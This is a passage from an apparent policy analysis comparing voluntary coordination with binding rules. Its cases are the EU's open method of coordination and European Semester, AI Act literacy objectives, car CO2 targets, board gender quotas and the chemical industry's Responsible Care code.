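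The SIEPS review describes the evidence as mixed, while Maláč, in *Otevřená metoda spolupráce jako nástroj evropeizace*, considers the method promising in theory but a failure in practice.

### What happened to the targets

Statistics on employment, poverty and research show whether countries reached their common targets, but they are a poor test of whether the method helped. Every member state took part, so there is no comparison group inside the EU, and the economic cycle affects most of the figures. The number of people at risk of poverty or social exclusion rose from 116 million in 2008 to 122 million in 2012, then fell to 109.2 million in 2018, still above the 2020 target of 96.1 million. The European Court of Auditors links the rise to the financial crisis and the fall to the recovery.

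The auditors expected the EU to meet six of its eight main targets for 2020, including those on employment and education. But governments had also accepted binding national targets for renewable energy and greenhouse gas emissions, so progress on those two cannot show what targets achieve without legal force.

Research spending is more relevant to firms, because the total depends heavily on what businesses invest. The EU aimed to raise research spending to 3% of GDP by 2010 and then set the same target for 2020. Spending rose from about 1.8% in 2000 to 1.93% in 2010 and 2.12% in 2018. It was still only 2.2% in 2024, according to the European Commission's *2026 European Semester* (2026), and China, which took no part in the coordination, had overtaken the EU. The auditors noted that governments had sustained their own research spending while business lagged behind. Two decades of coordination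 did not bring total spending close to 3%, though it might have been even lower without the target.

The EU also applied less pressure than its procedures allowed. In 2017, 17 countries that were not approaching their national research targets received no recommendation on research. In 2016, 18 countries had more people at risk of poverty or exclusion than before the crisis, and 11 of them received no recommendation specifically on poverty. Peer pressure cannot work on problems that nobody raises, so these omissions weaken the evidence against the method itself.

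### How many recommendations governments carry out

Implementation rates are more direct evidence of what governments did. The Commission grades progress on each recommendation on a five-point scale from "no progress" to "full implementation". The figures below combine those grades, as reported by the auditors and the Commission.

| Recommendations issued | Assessed after | Fully or substantially implemented | Some progress | All others |
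|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–2017 | About one year | 6% | 51% | 43% |
| 2011–2018 | Several years | 26% | 44% | 30% |
| 2025 | About one year | 10% | 40% | 50% |

The share of recommendations with at least some progress after a year was 50% for 2025, compared with an average of 57% in the Semester's first seven years. The share with substantial or full implementation rose slightly. Neither change is large, and the content of the recommendations varied from year to year. The Commission describes the latest result as good progress.

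A recommendation can be graded "some progress" once parliament has passed a measure, even if the government has not decided to put it into effect. Of the 50% in the latest assessment, four fifths had this grade, and an employer might not yet have noticed any of those reforms.

The Brussels think tank Bruegel converts the grades into an index. In 2015 it calculated that implementation had fallen from 40% in 2011 to 29% in 2014 and concluded that the Semester was not effective. But governments may have carried out the easy reforms first, leaving harder ones, which would make the decline weaker evidence against the Semester.

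For 2012 to 2014, Bruegel put average implementation at 44% for recommendations under the rules on public finances, 32% for those on economic imbalances and 29% for the rest. The public finance recommendations had the strongest legal basis and the highest rate, but governments still carried out less than half of what was recommended. Pressure from lenders, who also worry about deficits, may explain some of the difference. In *What drives implementation of the European Union's policy recommendations to its member countries?*, Wolff and Efstathiou find that economic and political factors explain only a small part of the variation.

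Bruegel's *Countries are still slow to follow European Union policy recommendations* (2024) cites earlier research finding that EU countries implemented the Semester's recommendations no more often than those of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that gives its members economic advice. If the EU's cycle of reporting and review made countries much more likely to follow advice, the EU's rate should have been higher. The comparison is only approximate because the two bodies do not always recommend the same things.

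### Money did not solve the problem

Funding could make up for the lack of sanctions, since money may persuade governments to act when praise would not. Between 2014 and 2020, the EU directed about 240 billion euros of its regional and social funds, 85% of the total examined, to areas that its recommendations covered. But according to a study cited by the auditors, the spending plans did not explain how the money would lead to the recommended reforms.

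The pandemic recovery fund tied money to the recommendations more explicitly. To qualify, a country had to submit a plan that addressed all or a significant part of its recommendations. The Commission gave every country the top grade on this test. Bruegel nevertheless found little increase in the implementation of the 2019 and 2020 recommendations that the plans were supposed to cover, and most of the increase concerned easier budgetary ones. By 2024, business and labour recommendations scored slightly above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, where about 0.5 means partial progress, and the other main categories were still below 0.5.

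Some high scores from that period reflect what was recommended more than how governments responded. In 2021 the Council advised most countries to keep supporting their economies through the pandemic, which they were already doing, and the average score was 0.83. Advice to carry out structural budget reforms scored 0.39. A high implementation rate is evidence of influence only if governments would otherwise have done something else.

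The Commission wants to use the funding channel again. Its proposal for the next long-term EU budget would require national plans to address all or a significant part of the challenges identified in the Semester, according to its *Questions and answers on the 2026 European Semester Autumn Package*. This is nearly the same test as before, and it will probably change little if every plan passes again.

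### Why defenders and critics disagree

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as an effect. Suppose that after a European review a government sets up a committee on poverty, consults charities about its national plan and starts publishing better figures, but adopts none of the recommended measures. Heidenreich and Zeitlin would call this procedural reform and consider it a real result, but it would barely count in Bruegel's index. Defenders of the method can add that better procedures may lead to better policy in ten years, and critics can reply that this claim is almost impossible to disprove.

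Defenders and critics also compare the method with different alternatives. Governments used it largely where they were unwilling to give the EU more power, so defenders can fairly compare it with having no common policy, and even small gains then look worthwhile. Critics compare it with binding law, or with the ambitions of the Lisbon meeting, and find it weak. Büchs's account complicates both positions, because the effect of a European objective depended on a domestic group using it to win an argument. The same objective may achieve nothing in a country where nobody takes it up.

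When legislators replace a binding duty with common objectives, the critics are right to compare coordination with the duty it replaced. Evidence that coordination is better than nothing cannot show that it is an adequate substitute for that duty.

### From a European training goal to an employer

Adult training shows how EU influence can weaken before it reaches a workplace. At Lisbon, heads of government called for a substantial yearly increase in investment in people's skills, agreements between employers and unions on lifelong learning, and a European award for particularly progressive firms. They also appealed to companies' sense of social responsibility, but no company had to respond.

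In 2003, governments added a target of having 12.5% of adults aged 25 to 64 in education or training by 2010. The EU reached only about 9%. The indicator included learning unrelated to work, so an evening class in Italian counted as much as a safety course paid for by an employer. A government could therefore come closer to the target without changing what any firm did.

Adult training has nonetheless stayed on governments' agendas for a quarter of a century, which is the kind of effect the method's defenders emphasise. In June 2026 the European Commission recommended that Estonia and Latvia expand training opportunities for low-skilled and older adults, and it cited Finland's digital learning initiatives for adults as an example of progress. Turning a recommendation into a national scheme is harder, as the implementation rates show.

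The monitoring largely does not cover the last step, from the scheme to the employer. The Commission grades what governments do, so a public course can count as progress even if employers give nobody time to attend it. Suppose that governments act on half of the recommendations about adult training, that half of the resulting schemes involve employers, and that one employer in five then trains more people. On average, 5% of employers would train more people (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2). If the national schemes were instead binding duties that led 70% of employers to train more, the figure would be 17.5%. These numbers are invented to illustrate why the form of the national measure may matter more to firms than the wording of the European objective.

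The method also makes little use of local and regional authorities, who are closest to employers. The auditors found that many recommendations depended on these authorities, but governments did not have to involve them in their national programmes. The Commission generally did not comment when a government failed to consult them or other interested groups.

### The AI Board's common objectives

Article 4(3) of the amended AI Act uses the language of this method. The AI Board must adopt recommendations that help the Commission and member states promote AI literacy, "including by setting out common objectives". According to the recitals, which give the reasons for the law, the Board should also ensure regular exchange between the Commission and member states. A broader forum, the Apply AI Alliance, is meant to let others join the discussion.

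| Part of the open method | Article 4(3) and its recital |
|---|---|
| Common objectives | Required, through Board recommendations |
| Timetable | None |
| Indicators or benchmarks | None |
| National plans or targets | None |
| Exchange between governments | Expected |
| Regular national reports | None |
| Peer review of results | None |
| Recommendations to individual countries | None |

The Board could add some of these parts itself, for instance by proposing an indicator in its recommendations, but no government would have to report on it. Choosing a good indicator would also be difficult without an established test of AI literacy at work. The share of AI-using employees who have attended a course would be easy to collect, but it would reward attendance whether or not anyone learned anything.

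The law directs the Board to existing European competence frameworks, which describe the skills people should have. The recital gives two examples, one on digital skills for citizens and one on AI literacy in primary and secondary schools. Neither was designed for a bank clerk who has to judge a credit score, so the Board would have to adapt them considerably for its objectives to guide firms.

The EU has a stronger procedure for its wider digital policy. The Digital Decade programme sets targets for 2030 and legally requires a report on progress. In its latest review, the European Commission (2026) examined 58 recommendations and graded progress on them as absent, limited, notable or significant. Article 4 does not require a similar review of AI literacy.

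The exchange of experience is further advanced, because the Commission already keeps a public collection of firms' AI literacy practices. But it does not evaluate or endorse them, and copying one does not automatically count as complying with Article 4. Firms can learn only so much from the collection, because it does not show whether the practices work. Governments can also help firms directly without waiting for common objectives. In Germany, about 100 AI instructors offer workshops and other support to small and medium-sized firms, according to the Bundesnetzagentur.

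It is unclear whether the Board has acted yet. The Bundesnetzagentur's guidance quotes the new paragraph and lists European and national support for firms, but mentions no recommendation adopted under that paragraph. Article 4(3) sets no deadline, and by early December 2026 it had been in force for just over four months.

The Board's objectives have one advantage over those agreed at Lisbon, because firms still have a binding duty to support their staff's AI literacy. If the Board recommended that people who use AI to make decisions about others should learn how the system fails, a national authority could ask a bank why its course left that out. The recommendation would not bind the bank, but it could influence what the authority accepts as a suitable measure. Under the Council's February draft, which placed no duty on firms, the same objective would have affected the bank only if its government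 had turned it into a law, a subsidy or an agreement with employers.

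## Car emissions and women on boards: voluntary targets that later became law

Common targets for governments affect firms only indirectly, but the European Union has also asked firms to meet voluntary targets for the carbon dioxide (CO2) that new cars emit and for the share of women on company boards. It later passed binding laws on both. The measures stayed much the same, so the voluntary and binding periods are fairly easy to compare. Both numbers improved faster under binding rules, although the voluntary targets probably had some effect. But the binding rules improved the measured numbers more than the underlying conditions. Because the law became stricter in both cases, they show what a binding duty adds but not what remains when one is downgraded to an encouraged practice.

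### The carmakers' commitment of 1998

In 1995, the average new car in the EU emitted 186 grams of CO2 per kilometre. National governments wanted to cut this to 120 g by 2005, or by 2010 at the latest. The European Parliament called for binding limits, but the European Commission preferred an agreement with ACEA, the association of European carmakers. Under the terms set out in the Commission's *Implementing the Community Strategy to Reduce CO2 Emissions from Cars* (1998), ACEA committed to an average of 140 g by 2008 for its members' new cars sold in the EU, 25% less than in 1995. The Japanese and Korean carmakers' associations made the same commitment for 2009. The Commission counted on taxes and fuel-economy labels to help close the remaining gap to 120 g.

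The target was collective, so no company had its own. The Commission's official reports would not mention individual companies' results, to avoid distorting competition. A carmaker that did little therefore risked neither a fine nor bad publicity, and could hope its competitors would lower the average. ACEA and the Commission monitored progress together, and national governments supplied registration data, which became the official source from 2002.

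The threat of legislation backed the agreement. In its *Commission Recommendation on the reduction of CO2 emissions from passenger cars* (1999), the European Commission announced that it intended to propose a law if ACEA missed the 2008 target or made too little progress towards it. It would judge progress mainly against a range of 165 to 170 g for 2003. The Commission would not propose the law if it was satisfied that ACEA could not be held accountable for the failure.

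### A quick start and a missed target

The European Commission's *Monitoring the CO2 emissions from cars in the EU* (2009) gives the yearly results up to 2007. The 2008 figure is the 153.3 g from the Commission's *Monitoring the CO2 emissions from new passenger cars in the EU* (2010), adjusted for a change in the test, as the Commission had adjusted the figures for 2001 to 2007.

| Year | Average for ACEA's new cars (g/km) | Diesel share of ACEA's new cars |
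|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 185 | 24% |
| 1996 | 183 | 24% |
| 1997 | 180 | 24% |
| 1998 | 178 | 27% |
| 1999 | 174 | 31% |
| 2000 | 169 | 36% |
| 2001 | 165 | 39% |
| 2002 | 165 | 44% |
| 2003 | 163 | 48% |
| 2004 | 161 | 52% |
| 2005 | 160 | 54% |
| 2006 | 160 | 55% |
| 2007 | 157 | 56% |
| 2008 | 152 | No comparable figure |

ACEA missed its target by about 12 g, cutting emissions by 33 g instead of the 45 g it needed. Zemo Partnership's *European new car CO2 emissions fell 3.3% in 2008* (2009) reports that the environmental group Transport & Environment also put the shortfall at 10 g or more.

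Most of the progress came early. ACEA's average entered the 2003 target range in 2000. From 2001 to 2006 it fell by only 1 g a year, while the target required more than 3 g. According to a European Parliament summary of one monitoring report, ACEA still promised its best efforts but could no longer confirm the concluding statement of its earlier reports.

The threat of legislation could explain this timing. Until ACEA reached the 2003 range, the Commission could have cited slow progress as a reason to legislate. Afterwards, the next test was years away. Technology could also explain the timing, because new direct-injection engines made diesel cars much more efficient in the late 1990s, and a carmaker can make that improvement only once. The emissions of ACEA's diesel cars fell by 13.1% between 1995 and 2001, compared with 8.5% for its petrol cars, according to the Council of the European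 Union. Its diesel cars' emissions did not fall between 2001 and 2007.

It is also unclear whether the commitment sped up progress overall. ACEA's average fell by 2.3 g a year both in the three years before the commitment and from 1998 to 2007. If emissions would have kept falling at the earlier pace anyway, the commitment and the threat together had cut them by about 6 g more by 2001, but slower progress afterwards cancelled this gain. However, carmakers may already have been trying to avoid a law during those earlier years, because the Commission had announced its strategy in 1995.

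Diesel cars emit less CO2 per kilometre than petrol cars, so their growing popularity would have lowered the average even if neither type had improved. ACEA's diesel share rose by 32 percentage points between 1995 and 2007, but its diesel cars emitted only 8 to 20 g less than its petrol cars, depending on the year. The switch to diesel directly accounts for 5 to 6 g of the 28 g fall, calculated by multiplying each year's rise in the diesel share by that year's gap and adding up the results. The full effect could be larger, because if buyers of big cars were the most likely to choose diesel, the remaining petrol cars would have been smaller and their average emissions would have fallen too. Cars were also getting heavier, which hid some of the technical progress.

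### A price for every gram

In February 2007 the Commission concluded that the EU would not reach 120 g by 2012 without further measures, and it proposed a law that December. In April 2009, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 443/2009* (2009) set an average of 130 g for new cars, which applied fully from 2015, and 95 g from 2020. Each manufacturer had its own target, which was less strict if its cars were heavy. The Commission had to publish every manufacturer's results each year and, from 2013, say whether each had complied. Under the old agreement manufacturers had been anonymous and only collectively responsible, so some of the law's effect may have come from changing that rather than from the fines.

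The fine depended on how far a manufacturer's average exceeded its target. Until 2018, the first gram cost 5 euros per car, the second 15, the third 25 and every further gram 95. From 2019, every gram cost 95 euros. If the earlier formula had applied to ACEA's 12 g shortfall in 2008, the fine would have been

5 + 15 + 25 + (9 × 95) = 900 euros per car

ACEA's members sold about 11.5 million cars in the EU that year, so together they would have owed about 10.4 billion euros, whereas they owed nothing under the voluntary agreement. A manufacturer that missed its target under the law was almost certain to be caught, because governments record the official emissions of every new car they register.

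The law also made the targets easier to meet than they looked. Only 65% of a manufacturer's cars counted in 2012, and a car that emitted less than 50 g counted as three and a half cars. Manufacturers could pool their results, and small ones could apply for their own targets.

### Emissions fell when a stricter target arrived

*CO2 emissions from new passenger cars in Europe* (Tietge, Dornoff and Mock, 2024) compares the pace of emissions reductions before and after the law. The last two rows of the table use newer European Environment Agency figures, with those for 2025 as reported by The Portugal News (2026).

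| Period | Target for the average new car | Change in average emissions |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2007 | Voluntary, 140 g by 2008 or 2009 | −1.9 g a year |
| 2007–2015 | Binding, 130 g by 2015 | −4.9 g a year |
| 2015–2019 | No stricter target until 2020 | +0.7 g a year |
| 2019–2020 | Binding, 95 g | −14 g |
| 2023–2024 | No stricter target until 2025 | About zero |
| 2024–2025 | Binding, 93.6 g on a tougher test | −10 g |

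Comparing only the first two periods could mislead, because emissions began falling faster before the law could have had much effect. The average for all new cars fell by 5.2 g in 2008, when the law was still a proposal, and by another 7.9 g in 2009, according to the European Commission (2010). The first fines could not come before 2012. Carmakers may have prepared early, but new models take years to develop. Record oil prices in 2008 gave buyers a reason to choose economical cars, and the financial crisis then reduced sales. In 2009 several governments paid people to scrap old cars, and Just Auto links part of that year's fall in emissions to a surge in sales of small cars.

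National taxes mattered too. In 2008, average CO2 emissions from new cars fell by 14.4 g/km in Finland, 9.3 g/km in France and 1.8 g/km in Italy, although all three countries faced the same proposed EU law. France had just begun to tax high-emission cars and subsidise low-emission ones. In the United Kingdom, the industry association SMMT (2010) observed that CO2-based taxes had drawn attention to emissions.

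These influences do not explain the whole difference. Even without the changes in 2008 and 2009, the average fell from 145.7 g in 2009 to about 120 g in 2015, or 4.4 g a year, which is more than twice the pace under the voluntary commitments.

The way emissions later stalled and then fell again is stronger evidence for the law's effect. Cheap fuel and declining diesel sales could help explain why emissions rose after 2015, but fuel was also cheap in 2020, when emissions fell by 14 g in a single year. Subsidies for electric cars contributed, but subsidies and other influences alone are unlikely to have produced large falls in both 2020 and 2025, the years when stricter targets took effect. The pattern also suggests a limit to what a binding duty can do, because manufacturers beat the 2015 target by about 10 g but average emissions then stopped falling until the next target approached.

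### In the laboratory and on the road

The targets apply to a laboratory test, but the climate is affected by what cars emit on the road. Once each gram in the test could cost up to 95 euros per car, manufacturers had a strong reason to design cars that did well in the test, even if they used no less fuel in ordinary driving. EU legislators saw this risk, and the 2009 law required the Commission to review the test by 2014 and propose changes so that it reflected cars' real emissions. A new procedure replaced the old test for monitoring from 2021. The European Environment Agency's *Average CO2 emissions per km from new passenger cars (2000-2023)* notes that the new test gives systematically higher results and official figures can still differ from actual emissions.

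The gap between cars' emissions in official tests and on the road was growing before the law and grew faster afterwards. The next table shows how much this could matter, using rounded official averages and assumed gaps that are roughly in line with comparisons between official figures and drivers' own fuel records.

| Year | Official average | Assumed extra emissions on the road | Resulting road average |
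|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 172 g | 10% | 189 g |
| 2007 | 159 g | 15% | 183 g |
| 2015 | 120 g | 40% | 168 g |

On these assumptions, the official average fell by 39 g between 2007 and 2015 but road emissions fell by only 15 g, so more than half of the official improvement appeared only in laboratory tests. Even so, road emissions fell by 1.9 g a year after 2007, compared with 0.9 g a year before. The binding rule would then have doubled the real pace of improvement, but also caused the official figures to greatly overstate it.

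Nearly all of the more recent falls came from selling more battery-electric and plug-in hybrid cars. Tietge and colleagues found that the average for new cars with combustion engines, including ordinary hybrids, had fallen by only 1 g since 2021, to about 136 g. Battery-electric cars emit no CO2 on the road, so the improvement from these cars is real. How much plug-in hybrids reduce emissions on the road depends on how often their owners charge them.

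### From recommendations to a law on boards

The EU began asking for more women in company leadership long before it turned to car emissions. In 1984 the Council recommended that governments promote women's participation in decision-making bodies, and in 1996 it recommended that they encourage the private sector to bring more women into decision-making at every level. Neither recommendation was binding. In 2010, women still held only about one in eight board seats at the largest listed companies.

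In March 2011 Viviane Reding, the EU justice commissioner, invited listed companies to sign a pledge to fill 30% of board seats with women by 2015 and 40% by 2020. That July the European Parliament urged companies to meet the same targets and called for a law by 2012 if companies and governments did too little. A year after Reding's invitation, only 24 companies had signed.

According to European Sources Online's *Directive (EU) 2022/2381 on improving the gender balance among directors*, the Commission proposed a law in 2012, but governments were deadlocked for years. They agreed on a position only in March 2022. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2022/2381* (2022) required the underrepresented sex to hold at least 40% of non-executive board seats, or 33% of all board seats, by 30 June 2026. Non-executive directors supervise a company, while executive directors also run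 it from day to day. Small and medium-sized companies are exempt.

The directive is weaker than those numbers suggest, because a company faces no penalty just for missing the target. Penalties apply only to breaches of duties such as selecting directors using clear criteria set in advance, normally preferring the underrepresented sex when candidates are equally qualified, and reporting on progress each year.

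Several countries adopted binding quotas before the EU did. Belgium, France and Italy adopted them in 2011, Germany in 2015, and Austria and Portugal in 2017, according to *Progress on gender equality is most notable on company boards* from the European Institute for Gender Equality (EIGE). EIGE is an EU agency that counts the directors of each country's largest listed companies.

### Quotas, soft measures and no action

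These differences make it possible to compare countries with binding quotas, countries with only soft measures such as voluntary targets or governance codes, and countries that did nothing. The law firm Slaughter and May gives figures for 2010 and 2024.

| National approach | Women on boards, 2010 | Women on boards, 2024 | Average rise per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding quota | 10.6% | 39.6% | 2.1 points |
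| Soft measures | 12.4% | 33.8% | 1.5 points |
| No action | 13.2% | 17.0% | 0.3 points |

The countries that ended up with quotas started with the fewest women on boards and finished with the most. But countries with soft measures gained about 70% as much as those with quotas, after subtracting the rise in countries that took no action from both.

The averages since 2010 probably understate the difference a quota made, because they include several years before most quota countries adopted theirs. The average for quota countries also combines mild rules with demanding ones. In 2021 quotas ranged from 25% in Greece to 40% in France and Italy, according to EIGE's *Legislative action makes a difference*.

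In another respect, the grouping favours quotas. EIGE's *Gender balance in largest listed companies* classifies each country by its most recent measure, so a country that used soft measures for years and then adopted a quota counts as a quota country throughout. Governments also choose their approach, and a quota may be easier to pass where voters and companies already want more women on boards. Such countries might have progressed faster than others even without a quota.

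EIGE's *Gender balance in business and finance 2025* has the latest figures. In October 2025, women held 38.2% of non-executive seats and 33.6% of all board seats across the EU. They held at least 40% of non-executive seats in nine countries, including Italy, France and Germany, but less than 20% in Bulgaria, Estonia, Cyprus, Hungary and Malta. This edition no longer groups countries by whether they have quotas, soft measures or neither, because most now have national laws that implement the directive. Its sample differs somewhat from the companies that the directive covers.

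Ireland made fast progress without an earlier quota. It relied on a voluntary initiative with government support, and women's share of non-executive seats rose from less than 40% to 48% in the three years to October 2025. Some Irish companies may have acted because the directive was coming. However, TU Graz's *Not all countries are ready for the EU Directive*, which analyses listed companies in 2024, finds that only countries with the most progressive quotas were meeting the directive's requirements. It argues that a quota's design, including its enforcement, matters more than having one.

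### Two kinds of company in Germany

Germany's 2015 law allows a comparison within one country. About 100 large listed companies whose employees elect half of the supervisory board had to fill at least 30% of that board's seats with women. If a company elected a man to a seat reserved for a woman, the election was void and the seat stayed empty. A much larger group of companies only had to set their own targets for their boards and senior managers, with no legal minimum.

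By 2020, women held more than a third of the seats on supervisory boards subject to the fixed quota, but well below 30% at other listed companies. Many companies that could choose their own target for women on the management board legally set it at zero. This was symbolic compliance, because they met the duty to set a target without committing to appoint any women.

The companies covered by the quota were already larger than the others, and unions had often nominated women for their employees' seats. The difference in women's share therefore cannot be attributed to the quota alone. The zero targets are more informative because they show what many companies did when the law required them to set a target but let them choose the number.

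### Whether the threat of quotas worked

From 2011, companies in every country without a quota faced the prospect of an EU law. In countries that took no action of their own, the share of women on boards rose by only 0.3 percentage points a year, so the threat alone seems to have had very little effect. The threat was not very credible, since governments blocked the proposal for almost a decade.

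A threat from a company's own government may have been more effective. Companies in countries with soft measures could see neighbouring countries adopt quotas and had reason to expect the same if they made no progress. But they also faced pressure from investors, published rankings and governance codes. The gap of 1.2 points a year between countries with soft measures and those that took no action reflects all these influences, plus any other differences between the countries, so it is a generous upper limit on what the threat of national legislation added.

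Progress did not speed up after the EU threat became law. Women's share of non-executive seats rose by 3.4 percentage points in the three years after October 2022, or 1.1 points a year, compared with an average of 1.7 points a year since 2012. Many companies were already near 40% and had little further to go, and a quarter of member states had not put the directive into national law by December 2025. Companies may also have noticed that they could not be fined just for missing the target. Figures from after the June 2026 deadline will be a better test of the law's effect.

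The carmakers' case suggests that a threat of legislation is more effective when it is tied to a dated checkpoint. ACEA made its fastest progress as it approached a checkpoint that the Commission had linked to legislation. The boards proposal also had target dates, but no company could tell whether governments would ever adopt it.

### More women on boards, but few in charge

Quotas clearly increased the number of women on boards. The directive's authors also hoped that this would help women reach senior positions throughout companies. So far the progress has been mostly among non-executive directors, which is where most of the rules apply. EIGE's figures for October 2025 show how little the two kinds of seat have to do with each other:

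| Country | Women among non-executive directors | Women among executive directors |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 50.7% | 7.4% |
| France | 48.8% | 18.4% |
| Ireland | 48.0% | 10.5% |
| Germany | 40.0% | 26.0% |
| Latvia | 33.3% | 28.6% |
| Estonia | 14.6% | 23.3% |
| EU | 38.2% | 18.5% |

Italy has one of the oldest quotas and the highest share of women among non-executives, but one of the lowest among executives. Estonia, which had no quota, has a higher share of women among executives than Italy or France, though small countries have few large listed companies, so a handful of appointments can change their figures. Across the EU, women's share of executive seats has risen by 0.6 percentage points a year since 2012, about a third of the pace for non-executives. The Jacques Delors Institute (2025) likewise concludes that quota laws did not affect the positions women hold within boards.

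Time may explain some of this, because a company can recruit a non-executive director from outside within months, while becoming a chief executive usually takes decades of experience. But Italy's quota dates from 2011, and its share of women executives shows little sign of a delayed effect. In 2021, Germany extended its rules to require the largest listed companies to have at least one woman on any management board with more than three members. Germany, the Netherlands and Latvia are now the only EU countries where women hold at least a quarter of executive seats.

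## Voluntary industry codes, from chemicals to pollution audits

Public bodies set the targets for car emissions and company boards, but many industries write their own codes and decide whether anyone checks compliance. Responsible Care, the chemical industry's code, is unusually easy to study because American plants must report their toxic emissions whether or not their owners belong to it. Membership does not seem to have made companies cut pollution faster, and the later introduction of outside audits made no measurable difference, although the code may have prevented accidents. Other research suggests that firms are more likely to keep such promises where government inspectors watch them closely.

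### What chemical companies promised after Bhopal

In December 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* reports that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of chemical companies fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Only people who lived near a plant distinguished one company from another, so no company could win back the public's trust alone. In a chapter published by the National Academies, Jennifer Nash observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that citizens and governments distrust or consider inherently unsafe.

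The Chemical Manufacturers Association, which represented most of the American industry by volume, adopted Responsible Care in 1989 and required every member to follow it. By 2000 the chemical industries of 45 countries had their own versions, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop.

American members accepted ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 practices. The codes covered pollution, process safety, workers' health, distribution, the handling of products by suppliers and customers, and emergency planning with neighbours. They prescribed practices but set no targets for results. The pollution code, for instance, called for continuing reductions in waste without specifying how large. A company could comply by phasing out a dangerous solvent or by using less paper in its offices.

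Each company graded its own progress once a year, its chief executive signed the result, and nobody outside the company had to check it. The association's policy was to expel members that persistently ignored the code, but it had never expelled one when King and Lenox wrote in 2000. Competition law also limits the penalties that rival companies can agree to impose on one another. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". In practice, a company that lagged received offers of help and faced embarrassment in front of other chief executives.

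Even a credible threat of expulsion might not have worried members much. Nash points out that firms can get many of a trade association's benefits, such as those from lobbying, without belonging to it.

### Members' emissions compared with everyone else's

King and Lenox followed 3,606 chemical plants, owned by about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. Of these firms, 130 belonged to Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996. Members were large and owned about a third of the plants. King and Lenox took their emissions figures from a public register to which American manufacturers must report their releases of toxic chemicals. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol, and compared each plant's total with the total expected for a plant of its size in its branch of the industry.

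The firms that joined were larger, better known and more dependent on chemicals than the others, as one would expect, since such firms had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. They also polluted more than similar firms. A company with high emissions has more to gain from a respectable label, and this code allowed companies to get one by assessing themselves.

After 1990, members reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each firm with itself over time to control for lasting differences between firms. But this was a weak test because it relied only on the few firms that joined or left after the start. King and Lenox found no sign that membership sped up reductions, though their evidence does not establish that it slowed them.

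The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. Non-members began to improve faster after 1990, while members continued at about their earlier pace. King and Lenox suggest that the code may have helped by drawing outsiders' attention to the companies that had not joined. If so, comparing members with non-members would understate the code's effect, because the code would have led non-members to improve too. However, any other pressure on non-members in those years would have produced the same pattern.

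### Allowing for who joins

Self-selection could make the code look more effective than it is, or less effective if firms that struggle to cut pollution join to get advice.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, dealt with this by looking for influences on a firm's decision to join that were unrelated to the plant they were studying. In their example, local pressure on Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey gives the whole company more reason to join Responsible Care, and if it joins, its plant in Louisiana becomes a member's plant too. The pressure in New Jersey should not directly change the Louisiana plant's emissions, so if those emissions change with the pressure, membership is the likely cause.

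Their final analysis, published in 2013, covered 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%, and its pollution relative to its size by 15.1%, compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution at the average plant was falling by 4% a year, so the 15.9% increase was equal to more than three years of that decline.

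The evidence that members did not improve is stronger than the evidence for how much their emissions rose. In an earlier version with 2,735 plants, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found no average effect in most of their calculations and an increase of 7% to 9% in some. The method also assumes that what happens at one plant does not affect another. If cleaner technology spread from New Jersey to Louisiana, the estimate would be biased in members' favor, so this cannot explain why they looked worse. But if Dow moved its dirtiest production from New Jersey to Louisiana to escape local pressure, emissions in Louisiana would rise for a reason other than the code.

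The unadjusted figures were very different, and a trade association could honestly have published them as proof of success. In the earlier version, air pollution relative to plant size fell by 11.8% a year among members between 1990 and 2000, compared with 2.6% among non-members. But members' plants may have had more room to improve, since King and Lenox found that poor performers generally cleaned up fastest.

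### Fewer accidents

The code did better on accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) used a similar method on 2,963 plants over the same years and found that membership made accidents less likely.

One code could plausibly prevent accidents while doing nothing for routine pollution. An explosion destroys a company's own equipment, can kill its staff and makes the news, whereas a legal release of solvent vapour costs the company little and attracts few reporters. Managers who learned at an association meeting how to prevent explosions therefore had their own reasons to use the advice. In terms of the decision model, safety practices brought the firm more direct benefit, so the code could work by spreading knowledge, even without a penalty.

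The code also seems to have protected the industry's reputation. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, measured how much an accident at one chemical company harmed the others. This harm increased after a major industry crisis and decreased once the industry formed its programme. Given the evidence on accidents, outsiders may have had good reason to trust members more. But a company that can share in a better reputation without cutting its emissions has less reason to cut them.

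### What outside auditors changed

In 2002 the American association announced an overhaul. The industry replied to the critical research by saying that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that outsiders would verify a new security programme, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

The association had another reason to change. Government rules covered 13% of the code's original activities in 1988 and 75% by 2002, according to a 2013 draft by Vidovic and colleagues. Membership no longer set companies apart, because the law now required much of what they had once promised voluntarily. Certification began in 2005. Accredited independent firms audited each member's headquarters and a sample of its plants. Every member had to pass by the end of 2007 and renew its certificate every three years.

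The association imposed certification on all its members at once, so researchers could compare how members' performance changed after 2005 with the change at plants that had never belonged. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, did this for 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible average effect on emissions, a result that held under several statistical assumptions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, examined 1,136 plants over the same years and found no statistically significant effect on accidents. Accidents are rare, so this study could have missed a moderate improvement. That is less of a problem for emissions, which plants report every year.

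The result may be due to what the auditors examined. They checked whether a company had a system for setting goals, carrying them out and reviewing progress, but the standard did not require any particular level of emissions, so a plant with excellent procedures and a modest goal could pass. This kind of certification makes it harder for a company to operate without a system, but still leaves room for symbolic compliance.

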